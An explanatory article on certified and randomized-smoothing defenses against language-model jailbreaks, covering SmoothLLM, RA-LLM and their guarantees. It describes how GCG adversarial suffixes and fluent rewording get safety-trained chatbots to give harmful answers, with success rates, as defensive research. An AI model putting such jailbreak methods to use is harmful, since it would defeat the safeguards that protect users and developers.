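# Randomized smoothing and certified defenses for language model prompts

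## What is a certified defense, and where did the idea come from?

A certified defense protects a machine-learning system against manipulated inputs and comes with a mathematical proof, called a certificate. The certificate shows that attacks within a stated set cannot change the system's decision, or can do so only with bounded probability. Researchers first developed such defenses for image classifiers, which assign labels such as "dog" or "truck" to pictures, and then for programs that sort texts by topic or sentiment. Since 2023, several groups have tried to apply the idea to chatbots, where the manipulated input is a prompt (the text a user sends) and the unwanted result is a harmful answer. Much of this work is based on randomized smoothing, which replaces a system's decision on an input with its average or majority decision over random alterations of that input.

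### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short runs of characters, often a word or part of one. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it builds an answer one token at a time. Developers train these models on text from the web, much of it unvetted, so the raw model can produce harmful content. They therefore add a further stage called safety training. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers use human feedback to steer a model until it declines harmful requests.

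Safety-trained models do not refuse harmful requests reliably. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the model refuses a request R when R is sent alone. An attacker can append a string to R, so that the prompt reads "R vex ]] lantern;; oblique two(". (This string is made up and has no effect.) A string that does get the model to answer is called an adversarial suffix. It is found by automated search and is often gibberish. The attacker can instead reword or reframe R in fluent text, for example as a line of dialogue in a novel. This kind of jailbreak is a plain-language attack, also called a semantic or prompt-level attack.

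Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that a computer can reliably find adversarial suffixes. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), changes the tokens in a 20-token suffix to make the model more likely to open its answer with an affirmative phrase, because an answer that opens that way tends to go on to the harmful content. At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changing a token would shift the output, to shortlist single-token replacements. It then tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, so the team ran the search on small open models and then tried the resulting suffixes on commercial ones.

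The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked prompts that draw a harmful answer according to a judge, which is the rule or model that decides whether a response is harmful. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8 percent of 388 harmful requests when they came alone, and with 86.6 percent when the attacker could try several suffixes and count any success. The rate rose from 8.0 to 46.9 percent for GPT-4, but only from 0 to 2.1 percent for Claude 2. These models date from 2023 and have since been superseded. In the same work, one author took requests where the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each, after which nearly every request went through. An attacker can therefore combine gibberish with fluent rewording.

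### Empirical and certified robustness

A defense has empirical robustness if the known attacks on it fail, and certified robustness if no attack in a stated set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This set is defined by the threat model, which specifies exactly what changes the defender assumes an attacker can make, such as replacing up to five words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as bounds on worst-case robustness. A failed attack gives only an upper bound, because a better search might find an input that this one missed, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

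Lower bounds are appealing because researchers kept breaking the many defenses proposed for image classifiers. An attacker can often change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier assigns a wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten of the recent methods they tested for detecting doctored images. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses without proofs from the latest ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine worked by depriving the attacker of useful gradients, sometimes unintentionally. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the threat model specified in each defense's paper.

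Some of these defenses altered the image at random before classifying it, which made any single gradient misleading. Attackers got around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Randomness can hide a weakness from a particular attack without removing it. Randomized smoothing also alters its inputs at random, so without a proof, failed attacks are only weak evidence that it is robust.

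Defenses have this record because one working attack refutes a defense, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work, as Athalye and colleagues point out. The pattern has continued with language models. Perplexity filters, which flag improbable text, target the gibberish that GCG produces, but Kumar and colleagues note that newer attacks evade them with natural-looking strings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds to the list of broken jailbreak defenses, using stronger adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense.

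### Gaussian smoothing for images

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced the version of randomized smoothing that later work builds on. Earlier papers had proposed the technique with looser guarantees. The method starts with any existing classifier, called the base classifier. To label an image, it makes many copies, adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs the base classifier on each one. The most common label is the smoothed classifier's answer.

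Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every image within a distance R of the original, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R is the certified radius, the size of the largest change for which the certificate holds. For text, the certified radius is a number of changed tokens or characters.

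If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "dog" and 10 percent "wolf", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could shift one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or a hundred pixels by 16 steps each, and the answer would still be "dog". The radius would be 1.16 if the classifier labeled 99 percent of the copies "dog", and 0.13 if it labeled 60 percent that way.

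The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with σ. Among all classifiers that label 90 percent of the old cloud "dog", the worst one for the defender divides the space along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. With only two labels, the share it still labels "dog" after a shift of length d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share from 90 to 61 percent, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half. Every other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as large a share after the shift. The bound is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

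For a neural network, p_A has no exact formula, so the method estimates it by sampling, which takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and a further 100,000 to bound its probability, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong certificate. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard benchmark, took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Larger radii need more copies because even unanimous samples leave some doubt about p_A. If all 100 copies agree, the formula supports a radius of at most about 1.5σ at that confidence level, and a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 copies.

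At radius 0.5, smoothing gave correct and certified labels to 49 percent of the ImageNet test images, with 67 percent accuracy on unaltered images. At radius 3, the two figures were 12 and 44 percent. Though these figures look modest, no other certified method worked at that scale, because the others had to analyze the network's layers, while smoothing only has to query the network. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) surveys later work that enlarged the radii by training the base classifier better and work that certified regions of other shapes. Zou and colleagues observe that practitioners almost never use the leading image defenses, including certified ones. They attribute this to heavy computation, lost accuracy and narrow threat models.

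### From pixels to words

Gaussian noise can't be meaningfully added to a word, so the first smoothing methods for text changed words at random instead. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) defends against an attacker who swaps words for synonyms from a known table. One such attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, from 91 to 20.1 percent on IMDB film reviews. SAFER makes many copies of a review, replaces each word with a random pick from a list of related words, and takes the majority label across the copies.

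Its certificate relies on a word and its synonym having similar lists, which makes random copies of the attacked review resemble random copies of the original. Suppose the attacker may swap two words, each of which shares at least 90 percent of its list with any of its synonyms. The probability of any label can then change by at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the attack cannot change the predicted label if the top label leads the runner-up by more than twice that, 0.38. Using 5,000 random copies per review and allowing the attacker to swap every word, Ye and colleagues certified correct labels for 87.35 percent of test reviews.

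Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object to relying on a known synonym table because a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses or rule out deliberate misspellings. Their method, RanMASK, masks random words in each copy of the text instead of replacing them with synonyms, then classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. In their illustration, an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". Three of five masked copies are classified as positive, one as negative and one as neutral, so the verdict stays positive.

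The guarantee comes largely from counting the copies in which the mask hides every changed word. Each of these is identical to a masked copy of the original text, so the attacker has no influence on it. For example, if nine in ten words are masked in a 38-word news item, about the average length in the AG News collection, four words stay visible. If the attacker changes five words, about 55 percent of the copies show none of them. The verdict holds whatever the five new words are, provided that roughly nine in ten of those unaffected copies support it. If the attacker changes a sixth word, fewer than half of the copies are unaffected, and the guarantee no longer holds.

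The median certified radius that Zeng and colleagues report for AG News is also five words. They used 1,000 masked copies for a prediction and 5,000 for a certificate. On short sentiment snippets, the median was at most two words. With 90 percent of the words masked, accuracy on these snippets fell to about chance, because the mask usually hides the one word that carries the sentiment. Later methods still built on this one, including *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to models that rank texts.

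### What changes when the input is a prompt

Prompts, like news items and film reviews, are made of discrete tokens, with nothing halfway between one token and another. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as a random alteration, such as a swapped character, a masked word or a deleted token, and that choice limits which attacks the certificate can cover. SAFER and RanMASK both count substitutions in a text of fixed length. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids such certificates. Their method deletes random tokens and covers insertions, but its median certified radius ranged from only two to eight edits across five text datasets.

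That is little against a suffix of 20 tokens. Attacks on images make small changes because a person might look at the picture, and synonym attacks have to preserve the meaning. Neither constraint applies to a jailbreaker, who is the chatbot's user and has nobody to hide the string from. Kumar and colleagues stress that a suffix can work even if it is obvious to any human reader and longer than the request it follows, so certificates that assume small changes fit this threat model badly.

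Chatbots also differ from image classifiers in their output. An image classifier returns one of a fixed list of labels, so counting votes is trivial. A chatbot returns free text, and two harmless answers to the same prompt may not have a sentence in common, so something has to turn the text into a yes or a no before anyone can take a majority. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, apply a judge to the model's answers to randomly perturbed copies of the prompt. Erase-and-check, the method of Kumar and colleagues, instead applies a safety filter to versions of the prompt with tokens deleted. The filter is a classifier that labels prompts, rather than responses, as harmful or safe. Robey and colleagues concede that deciding whether a response is objectionable is hard and often subjective, and for their analysis they assume a function that does it. In practice the function may be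 anything from a search for a telltale opening phrase to a second language model. A certificate for such a system concerns the yes-or-no decision, so it can't correct mistakes made by the judge or filter. If a filter passes a harmful request that contains no attack, a proof about added text doesn't help.

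## How does SmoothLLM work, and what did its first tests show?

SmoothLLM grew out of an observation about the suffixes that GCG finds: most of them stop working when a few characters change. Robey and colleagues generated suffixes for two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, using AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. With the suffixes intact, Vicuna complied with 98 percent of the requests and Llama 2 with about 51 percent. The team then left the requests alone and altered 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent of the characters in each suffix at random. At nearly every one of these levels, the attack success rate fell by at least half. At 10 percent, which is nine or ten characters of a typical suffix, it fell below 1 percent for some kinds of alteration. (The paper's text credits inserted characters and altered blocks with this result, while the caption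 of its chart credits scattered replacements.)

The way GCG searches probably explains much of this fragility. It tunes an exact sequence of tokens without testing whether the suffix survives a typo. Changing one character can also change how the text splits into tokens, so the model may receive several unfamiliar tokens in place of the one GCG chose. The request before the suffix tolerates noise much better, because a language model can still understand a sentence with a few wrong letters. If random noise breaks the suffix but leaves the request legible, the model receives roughly what it would have received without the attack, and it refuses. SmoothLLM therefore depends on the model's readiness to refuse the plain request.

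### The algorithm

SmoothLLM wraps an existing model and needs neither retraining nor access to the model's internals. It cannot detect whether a prompt contains a suffix or where one begins, so it perturbs the whole prompt. It makes N copies and independently alters q percent of the characters in each. It draws new characters at random from a set of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and other printable characters.

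Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of perturbation. At q = 10 percent, the 30-character question "What is the capital of France?" gets three changes. An insert perturbation picks three characters at random and adds a random character after each, as in "Wha%t is thke capital of Fra^nce?". A swap perturbation replaces the chosen characters with random ones, as in "Wh@t is the capi;al of FranKe?". A patch perturbation replaces three consecutive characters, as in "What is the c#9Qtal of France?".

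The model answers all N copies, and a judge marks each response 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not. The vote is 1 if the share of 1s exceeds a threshold γ, normally one half, and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. SmoothLLM then shows the user only one response, picked at random from those whose marks match the vote.

For example, a prompt might contain a harmful request of 72 characters followed by a suffix of 96, the average lengths in the Llama 2 tests. With N = 5 and swaps at q = 10 percent, SmoothLLM makes five copies and changes 16 characters in each, on average about nine in the suffix and seven in the request. If the model refuses four copies and complies with one, in which few of the changes hit the suffix, the share of jailbreaks is one in five, the vote is 0, and the user receives one of the four refusals. If the model complies with three copies, the share is three in five,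 the vote is 1, and the user receives one of the three harmful answers, because SmoothLLM has no refusal message of its own.

Voting helps only if the model is more likely than not to respond harmlessly to a single copy. If the model complies with each copy with probability 0.2, five copies give a harmful majority 5.8 percent of the time, and ten copies 0.6 percent. If that probability is 0.6, voting over five copies raises the attacker's chance of success from 60 to 68 percent. Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee from this arithmetic by assuming that a suffix fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra, in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, object that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

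### What the judge looks for

For the GCG tests on open models, Robey and colleagues judged responses by checking for 13 phrases taken from Zou and colleagues' code, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A response that contains any of them counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as a jailbreak. The list for commercial models is longer and includes some odd entries, such as "positivity" and "self-care". For other attacks, Robey and colleagues used the judges that came with those attacks, which were the safety classifier Llama Guard in one case and GPT-4 in two others.

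A phrase list shows whether the model declined, but not whether its response is harmful. "The capital of France is Paris" contains none of the 13 phrases, so this judge marks it 1, just as it would a harmful answer. A vote of 1 therefore means only that the model answered most of the copies, as it does for nearly every ordinary question, and a system that blocked every prompt with that vote would block prompts from almost all of its users. With a judge that can recognize harm, blocking would be feasible, and SmoothLLM would miss an easy safeguard by returning a response anyway.

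Using the list to classify replies can mistake a harmful answer for a refusal if it happens to include "I do not" or "As an", and can count a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a jailbreak if it contains none of the listed phrases. In an example from Robey and colleagues, Llama 2 replied at q = 20 percent that the statement was not factually coherent and did not make sense, and this counted as a successful attack. With four copies or fewer, the measured attack success rate was therefore sometimes higher at q = 20 percent than at lower rates. Robey and colleagues call the point where noise destroys a prompt's meaning the incoherency threshold, and they advise keeping q well below it.

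### Answering from the original prompt

SmoothLLM lowers the quality of answers even when nobody is attacking, because the user gets an answer to a garbled copy of the question. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that raises the vote threshold γ from one half to (N − 1)/N, so the vote is 1 only if all N responses are jailbreaks. If even one response is harmless, the vote is 0 and the variant returns the model's answer to the unperturbed prompt.

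Across four models, GCG succeeded on 0 to 2 percent of requests against the variant with N = 10 and q = 5 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent against the standard version. On an instruction-following benchmark, the variant matched the undefended model at every noise level.

The rule as printed cannot produce the first of these results. If an attacker sends a working suffix and the model refuses nine of the ten copies, the vote is 0 and the system returns the model's answer to the original prompt. That prompt still contains the suffix, so the jailbreak succeeds. Both results would make sense if the experiments used a refusal-phrase judge and the opposite rule, and they may have used something similar. Under that rule, the system answers the original prompt only if the model answered every copy, and otherwise returns a refusal.

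Another remedy is to vary a prompt's wording instead of its characters, for instance by paraphrasing it. Robey and colleagues suggested this as future work, and all four later co-wrote *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025).

### Results against GCG suffixes

The main tests used transfer attacks, in which Robey and colleagues ran GCG against undefended Vicuna and Llama 2 models and then replayed the resulting suffixes against SmoothLLM. They varied N from 2 to 10 and q from 5 to 20 percent and repeated every test five times. Setting q to 5 percent was enough to halve the attack success rate on both models. With swap perturbations and more than six copies, the success rate fell below 1 percent on both, from 98 percent on Vicuna and about 51 percent on Llama 2.

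Using two copies already made a large difference and required one extra query to the model. The attack success rates (in percent) for q = 10 percent were as follows.

| Model | Undefended | Insert, N = 2 | Swap, N = 2 | Patch, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama 2 | 52.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

The tie rule accounts for part of this gain. With two copies, one harmless response is enough for a vote of 0, so the attack succeeds only if the judge marks both responses as jailbreaks. Patches did worst, probably because a solid block can miss the suffix. In a prompt of the average Llama 2 length, a patch can land in 153 positions, and in 57 of them it falls entirely within the request.

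The 13.9 percent success rate for swaps on Vicuna is higher than the fragility test would suggest. In that test, changing 10 percent of a suffix's characters could push the success rate below 1 percent, and requiring two successes instead of one should lower it further. But SmoothLLM also garbles the request, which the fragility test did not do. Some of the 13.9 percent may be confused replies that the phrase list scored as jailbreaks, or replies to requests too garbled for the model to recognize as harmful.

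The paper's main result is an attack success rate below 1 percent with SmoothLLM on seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two versions of Claude. Several of these models were rarely fooled even without the defense. Suffixes found on Vicuna worked on 28.7 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 and 24.9 percent with PaLM 2, but on 5.6 percent with GPT-4 and less than 2 percent with either Claude. Robey and colleagues ran each commercial model once because of limits on how often they could query it.

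The headline figures also come from the best combination the team found after trying five values of q and six values of N. Whoever runs a chatbot has to choose N and q before an attack, so picking the best setting after testing makes the defense look more effective than it would be in use.

A separate comparison at a single setting, N = 10 and q = 5 percent, suggests that the result isn't just a product of the sweep. It used JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark that tests every defense with the same requests, attack prompts and judge. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 58 to 1 percent on Vicuna and from 34 to 1 percent on GPT-3.5. The undefended rate for Llama 2 was only 2 percent on this benchmark, against about 51 percent on AdvBench, so how vulnerable an undefended model appears depends heavily on the set-up. Figures this small are also noisy. At the same setting, the paper lists the attack success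 rate on GPT-4 with SmoothLLM as 0 percent in one table and 3 percent in another.

The same comparison included a perplexity filter, which rejected any prompt more improbable than the most improbable plain request in the benchmark. Averaged over the four models, GCG succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against the filter and 0.75 percent against SmoothLLM. Deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary brought the average down from 23.75 to 3.75 percent. A filter requires only one pass over the prompt and no extra answers, so these results give no reason to choose SmoothLLM if GCG is the only concern.

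The case for SmoothLLM therefore has to rest on other attacks. It did better than the filter on PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in fluent language. It also cut the success rates of RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, two other automated methods of producing suffixes, to nearly zero. An adaptive version of GCG that Robey and colleagues built did no better against it than ordinary GCG. In the 2024 revision of the paper, they described the method as the state of the art against these attacks, but in the abstract of the 2025 journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they claimed only "improved robustness".

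### RA-LLM: deleting tokens and counting refusals

The month before SmoothLLM appeared, Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar defense, RA-LLM, in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. RA-LLM deletes tokens instead of changing characters. It also doesn't need a judge of harm, because it only checks whether the model refuses.

RA-LLM first sends the prompt to the model unaltered. If the response contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", RA-LLM rejects the request. Otherwise it makes n copies of the prompt, deletes a random share p of the tokens from each, and has the model begin an answer to each copy. Ten tokens per answer are enough, because refusals usually appear in the opening words. If the share of refused copies exceeds a threshold t, RA-LLM rejects the request. If not, the user receives the answer to the unaltered prompt. The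 default settings are n = 20, p = 0.3 and t = 0.2, so RA-LLM rejects the request if the model refuses at least five of the 20 copies.

To beat SmoothLLM, an attacker needs the model to comply with more than half of the copies. To beat RA-LLM, the attacker needs it to comply with at least four in five copies and with the original prompt. Ordinary users also benefit from RA-LLM because they never receive an answer to a garbled question, but it may reject their prompts needlessly. In an example from Cao and colleagues, "Do you like apples?" becomes "Do you apples?", and a model might reply that it cannot answer. RA-LLM would count this reply as a refusal, so Cao and colleagues do not set t to zero. The phrase list in the SmoothLLM tests could instead count a confused reply as a jailbreak.

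They tested RA-LLM on 150 harmful requests for which GCG had found a working suffix, and counted an attack as successful if the response lacked typical refusal text. With suffixes tailored to each request, the defense cut the success rate from 98.7 to 10.7 percent on a smaller version of Vicuna and from 96.0 to 6.7 percent on Guanaco, another open model. Suffixes built to work across many requests and models succeeded about as often against the defense, at 11.3 percent on Vicuna and 8.7 percent on Guanaco. With the defense, Vicuna answered 98.7 percent of 150 ordinary search-engine questions, down from 99.3 percent, and Guanaco answered 92.0 percent, down from 95.3. Raising t to 0.35 removed the loss on Vicuna but increased GCG's success rate there to 15.3 percent.

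For each attack that got past RA-LLM, the model complied with at least four in five of the sampled copies, although every copy had lost 30 percent of its tokens. Either these suffixes still work after heavy deletion, or deletion had removed the words in the requests that would have made the model refuse. As in the SmoothLLM tests, a perplexity filter was at least as good against GCG, letting through none of the attacks on Vicuna and 4 percent of those on Guanaco. The filter failed completely against handwritten jailbreaks, and Cao and colleagues base their argument for RA-LLM on those.

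Cao and colleagues also prove a guarantee, adapting the argument that Zeng and colleagues used for masked text. Suppose an attacker inserts a block of M tokens anywhere in a harmful request of L tokens. The attacker can influence only the copies in which some part of the block survives deletion. RA-LLM keeps K = (1 − p)(L + M) tokens per copy, so if L is large enough for deletion to be able to remove the whole block, the probability that some part of it survives is

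c = 1 − C(L, K) / C(L + M, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The theorem assumes that when meaningless padding replaces the attack, the model refuses random copies of the padded request with probability greater than t + c, wherever the padding sits. Then RA-LLM will reject the attacked prompt whatever the attacker's M tokens are, provided that it samples enough copies. The extra c covers the worst case, in which the model complies with every copy that contains any of the attacker's tokens.

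At the default settings, this condition is almost impossible to meet. For one inserted token, c is 0.7, so the model would have to refuse more than 90 percent of the padded copies. For two tokens, the chance that deletion removes both is less than 9 percent, so c is greater than 0.91 and t + c is greater than 1.11, which no probability can reach. The guarantee therefore covers at most one inserted token, while a GCG suffix has 20. To cover 20 tokens at the same threshold, RA-LLM would have to delete more than 92 percent of every prompt, leaving the model very little of the request to respond to.

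## What does SmoothLLM's certificate prove?

RA-LLM's theorem holds for any tokens an attacker might insert, but at the default settings it covers at most one inserted token. Robey and colleagues' result for SmoothLLM covers suffixes of about 100 characters, but only by assuming that the suffix is fragile. The result is a formula for the defense success probability, the chance that SmoothLLM returns an answer that is not a jailbreak. The prompt is fixed in this calculation, and the only randomness is in how SmoothLLM alters its copies of the prompt.

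### The k-unstable assumption

Suppose a request G followed by a suffix S jailbreaks a model. The suffix is k-unstable if replacing it with another string of the same length makes the attack fail exactly when the new string differs from S in at least k positions. If k = 5, the attack still works when up to four characters change and fails when five or more do.

The number k is how many characters the defender has to change to break the attack, so defenders want it to be small. It is easily confused with a certified radius, which is how many characters the attacker may change and which defenders want to be large.

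### From one copy to the vote

The proof first works out α, the probability that a single copy draws a harmless answer. A swap perturbation picks M of the prompt's m characters, where M is q times m rounded down, and replaces each with a random character. If the suffix makes up m_S of the m characters, the chance that exactly i of the picks land in it is

h(i) = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

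where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the ways to pick i characters from the suffix and the other M − i from the request. The denominator counts all the ways to pick M characters from the prompt. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the odds of drawing i red balls from a bag of red and white ones.

A character that SmoothLLM picks does not always change. The replacement comes from a set of 100 characters, so one time in 100 it is the same as the original. Given i picks in the suffix, the chance that at least k of them produce a real change is

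r(i) = Σ C(i, ℓ) · 0.99^ℓ · 0.01^(i − ℓ), summed over ℓ from k to i.

Under the k-unstable assumption, a copy is harmless exactly when its suffix has at least k real changes. So α is the sum of h(i) · r(i) for i from k to the smaller of M and m_S.

The second step is the vote. SmoothLLM alters its N copies independently, so the number of harmless answers behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. A tie counts in the defender's favor, so half the copies are enough:

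defense success probability = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The June 2024 revision of the SmoothLLM paper has an error in the first step. It prints C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i) because a lemma in the appendix chooses the i characters from the M picks rather than from the suffix. Suppose a prompt has three characters, the last two are the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes one character. The probability that it changes a suffix character is C(2, 1) · C(1, 0) / C(3, 1) = 2/3, but the printed version gives C(1, 1) · C(1, 0) / C(3, 1) = 1/3. The printed version also gives 1/3 for missing the suffix, so the two probabilities add up to 2/3 instead of 1.

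Robey (2024) repeats the error in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, while Kumarappan and Mehrotra print the correct count. The error seems to be only in the typesetting. For a prompt of average length with k = 2 and q = 5 percent, the printed formula would put α at 0.04 percent, and SmoothLLM's vote would almost never stop the attack. Robey and colleagues say their charts show strong guarantees even at low N and q, so they presumably used the correct count to draw them.

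### How much depends on k

The average prompt in the Llama 2 tests had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 5 percent, SmoothLLM replaces eight characters per copy, on average 4.6 of them in the suffix. If breaking the attack takes at least two changed characters in the suffix (k = 2), the chance α that a copy breaks it is 98.7 percent. If k = 5, α is 51.4 percent, because four or fewer of the replaced characters are in the suffix 47 percent of the time, and a replacement sometimes repeats the original character.

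With N = 10 copies, the corrected formula gives these results:

| k | One copy is harmless (α) | The attack beats the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | about 1 time in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 93.0% | about 1 time in 53,000 |
| 4 | 77.4% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 51.4% | 34.4% |
| 6 | 24.2% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 0.9% | more than 99.99% |

The defense is the same in every row, but it almost always stops a suffix that tolerates three changes and almost never stops one that tolerates five. Much of this difference comes from the vote, which amplifies whichever outcome is likelier for a single copy. Robey and colleagues write that the defense success probability rises with N and q. But at k = 5, where α is barely above one half, going from 10 to 20 copies lowers it from 65.6 to 63.5 percent because ties become rarer.

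Raising q to 10 percent helps against an attack with k = 5, which would then beat the vote about once in 20 billion tries. But an attack with k = 11 would still succeed 95 percent of the time, and 11 characters is about a ninth of the suffix. A higher q also garbles the user's question more, which limits how far a defender can raise it.

Robey and colleagues derive a second formula for patch perturbations, where k matters much less. A block of eight characters can start at 161 places in the average prompt. It lies wholly inside the suffix in 89 of them and misses the suffix entirely in most of the others. With ten copies, the defense success probability is 82 percent for k = 2, 78 percent for k = 5 and 65 percent for k = 8. Patches therefore give a weaker guarantee than swaps when k is small and a stronger one when k is large, so a defender who doesn't know k can't tell in advance which guarantee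 is stronger.

### What the proof takes for granted

Given its assumption, the theorem is elementary and, with the count corrected, sound for damage to the suffix. But k depends on the attack. A defender who receives a prompt doesn't know whether it contains a suffix or how many changes that suffix would survive, so SmoothLLM cannot compute a guarantee for a given prompt. An attacker can look for a suffix that survives more changes, and the proof sets no limit on how many a suffix can survive.

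SmoothLLM's certificate covers one suffix at a time, and only if that suffix is fragile, whereas the image certificate of Cohen and colleagues covers every change within its radius. SmoothLLM's threat model is "all k-unstable suffixes", and whether a suffix is k-unstable depends on how the model responds to it as well as on what the attacker typed.

Read literally, the assumption is also too strong to hold for most models that can be jailbroken. If S is k-unstable, every string of the same length that differs from it in k or more places must fail. GCG can find different suffixes for the same request, and two of them may differ in almost every position. If both work and have the same length, neither is k-unstable for any small k. A fluent sentence of the right length that jailbroke the model would violate the assumption too. The assumption also requires the attack to survive any change to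 fewer than k characters. For k = 5, every variant with exactly four changed characters must still work, and a 96-character suffix has more than 300 trillion of those.

The second half of the definition is harmless, because a variant that fails earlier than expected only helps the defender. The first half matters, but mainly for changes SmoothLLM is likely to make, and random typos will hardly ever turn one working suffix into another. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and offer it as a way to choose N and q, a more modest purpose than the word "certificate" suggests.

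Another gap is that the definition of k-unstable keeps the request G intact and varies only the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM perturbs the whole prompt. In the example above, an average of 3.4 of the eight changes land in the request, but the proof classifies a copy as harmless based only on the number of changes in the suffix. Damage to the request could help the defense if the model can no longer interpret what the user wants, or hurt it if a misspelled word no longer triggers a refusal. The formula leaves out both effects, so it isn't strictly a lower bound even for a k-unstable suffix.

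### Replacing the threshold with a measured curve

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra proposed a weaker assumption. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if at most a fraction ε of SmoothLLM's random copies with at least k changed suffix characters still jailbreak the model. The guarantee can therefore hold even if an occasional changed copy still works, or if there is another working suffix that random changes will practically never produce. The definition also depends on the model's response to the whole perturbed prompt, so in principle it accounts for damage to the request.

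The new bound follows quickly. Let P be the chance that at least k picks land in the suffix, which is the sum of h(i) over every i from k upward. Then

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P,

and putting this lower bound into the same voting formula gives a lower bound on the defense success probability. The bound pessimistically treats every copy with fewer than k picks in the suffix as a jailbreak. It is slightly optimistic elsewhere, because it drops the correction for replacements that repeat the original character. In the earlier example with k = 5 and ε = 0, it gives 52.7 percent where the original formula gives 51.4.

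To find realistic values for k and ε, Kumarappan and Mehrotra ran GCG and PAIR on 500 harmful requests against small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often the attacks still worked after i random changes. In every combination, the attack success rate fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero. They fitted it with an exponential curve, a · e^(−b·i) + c. The reasoning is that a suffix relies on a few critical characters. If each change has the same chance of hitting one, the share of attacks that escape shrinks by a constant factor per change, and c is the share that survives however many changes are made.

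For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the fitted curve is 0.292 · e^(−0.376·i) + 0.013, where i is the number of changes. The attack success rate on this curve is 21 percent after one change, 5.8 percent after five and 2.0 percent after ten, and it never falls below 1.3 percent. Kumarappan and Mehrotra take the lack of a sudden drop as strong evidence against the k-unstable assumption. The gradual decline alone is weaker evidence than that, because averaging over 500 suffixes, each with a different sharp threshold, would also produce a smooth curve. The 1.3 percent floor is harder to reconcile with the assumption, but some of it may come from the jailbreak detector, since they note that the floor's height depends on how the detector handles each model's answers.

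Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of an organization that wants SmoothLLM to defend Llama 2 against GCG with at least 95 percent probability. The organization accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5 percent at 5.49 character changes, so k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and q = 10 percent, SmoothLLM changes 24 characters per copy, and they conclude that N = 10 copies are typically enough.

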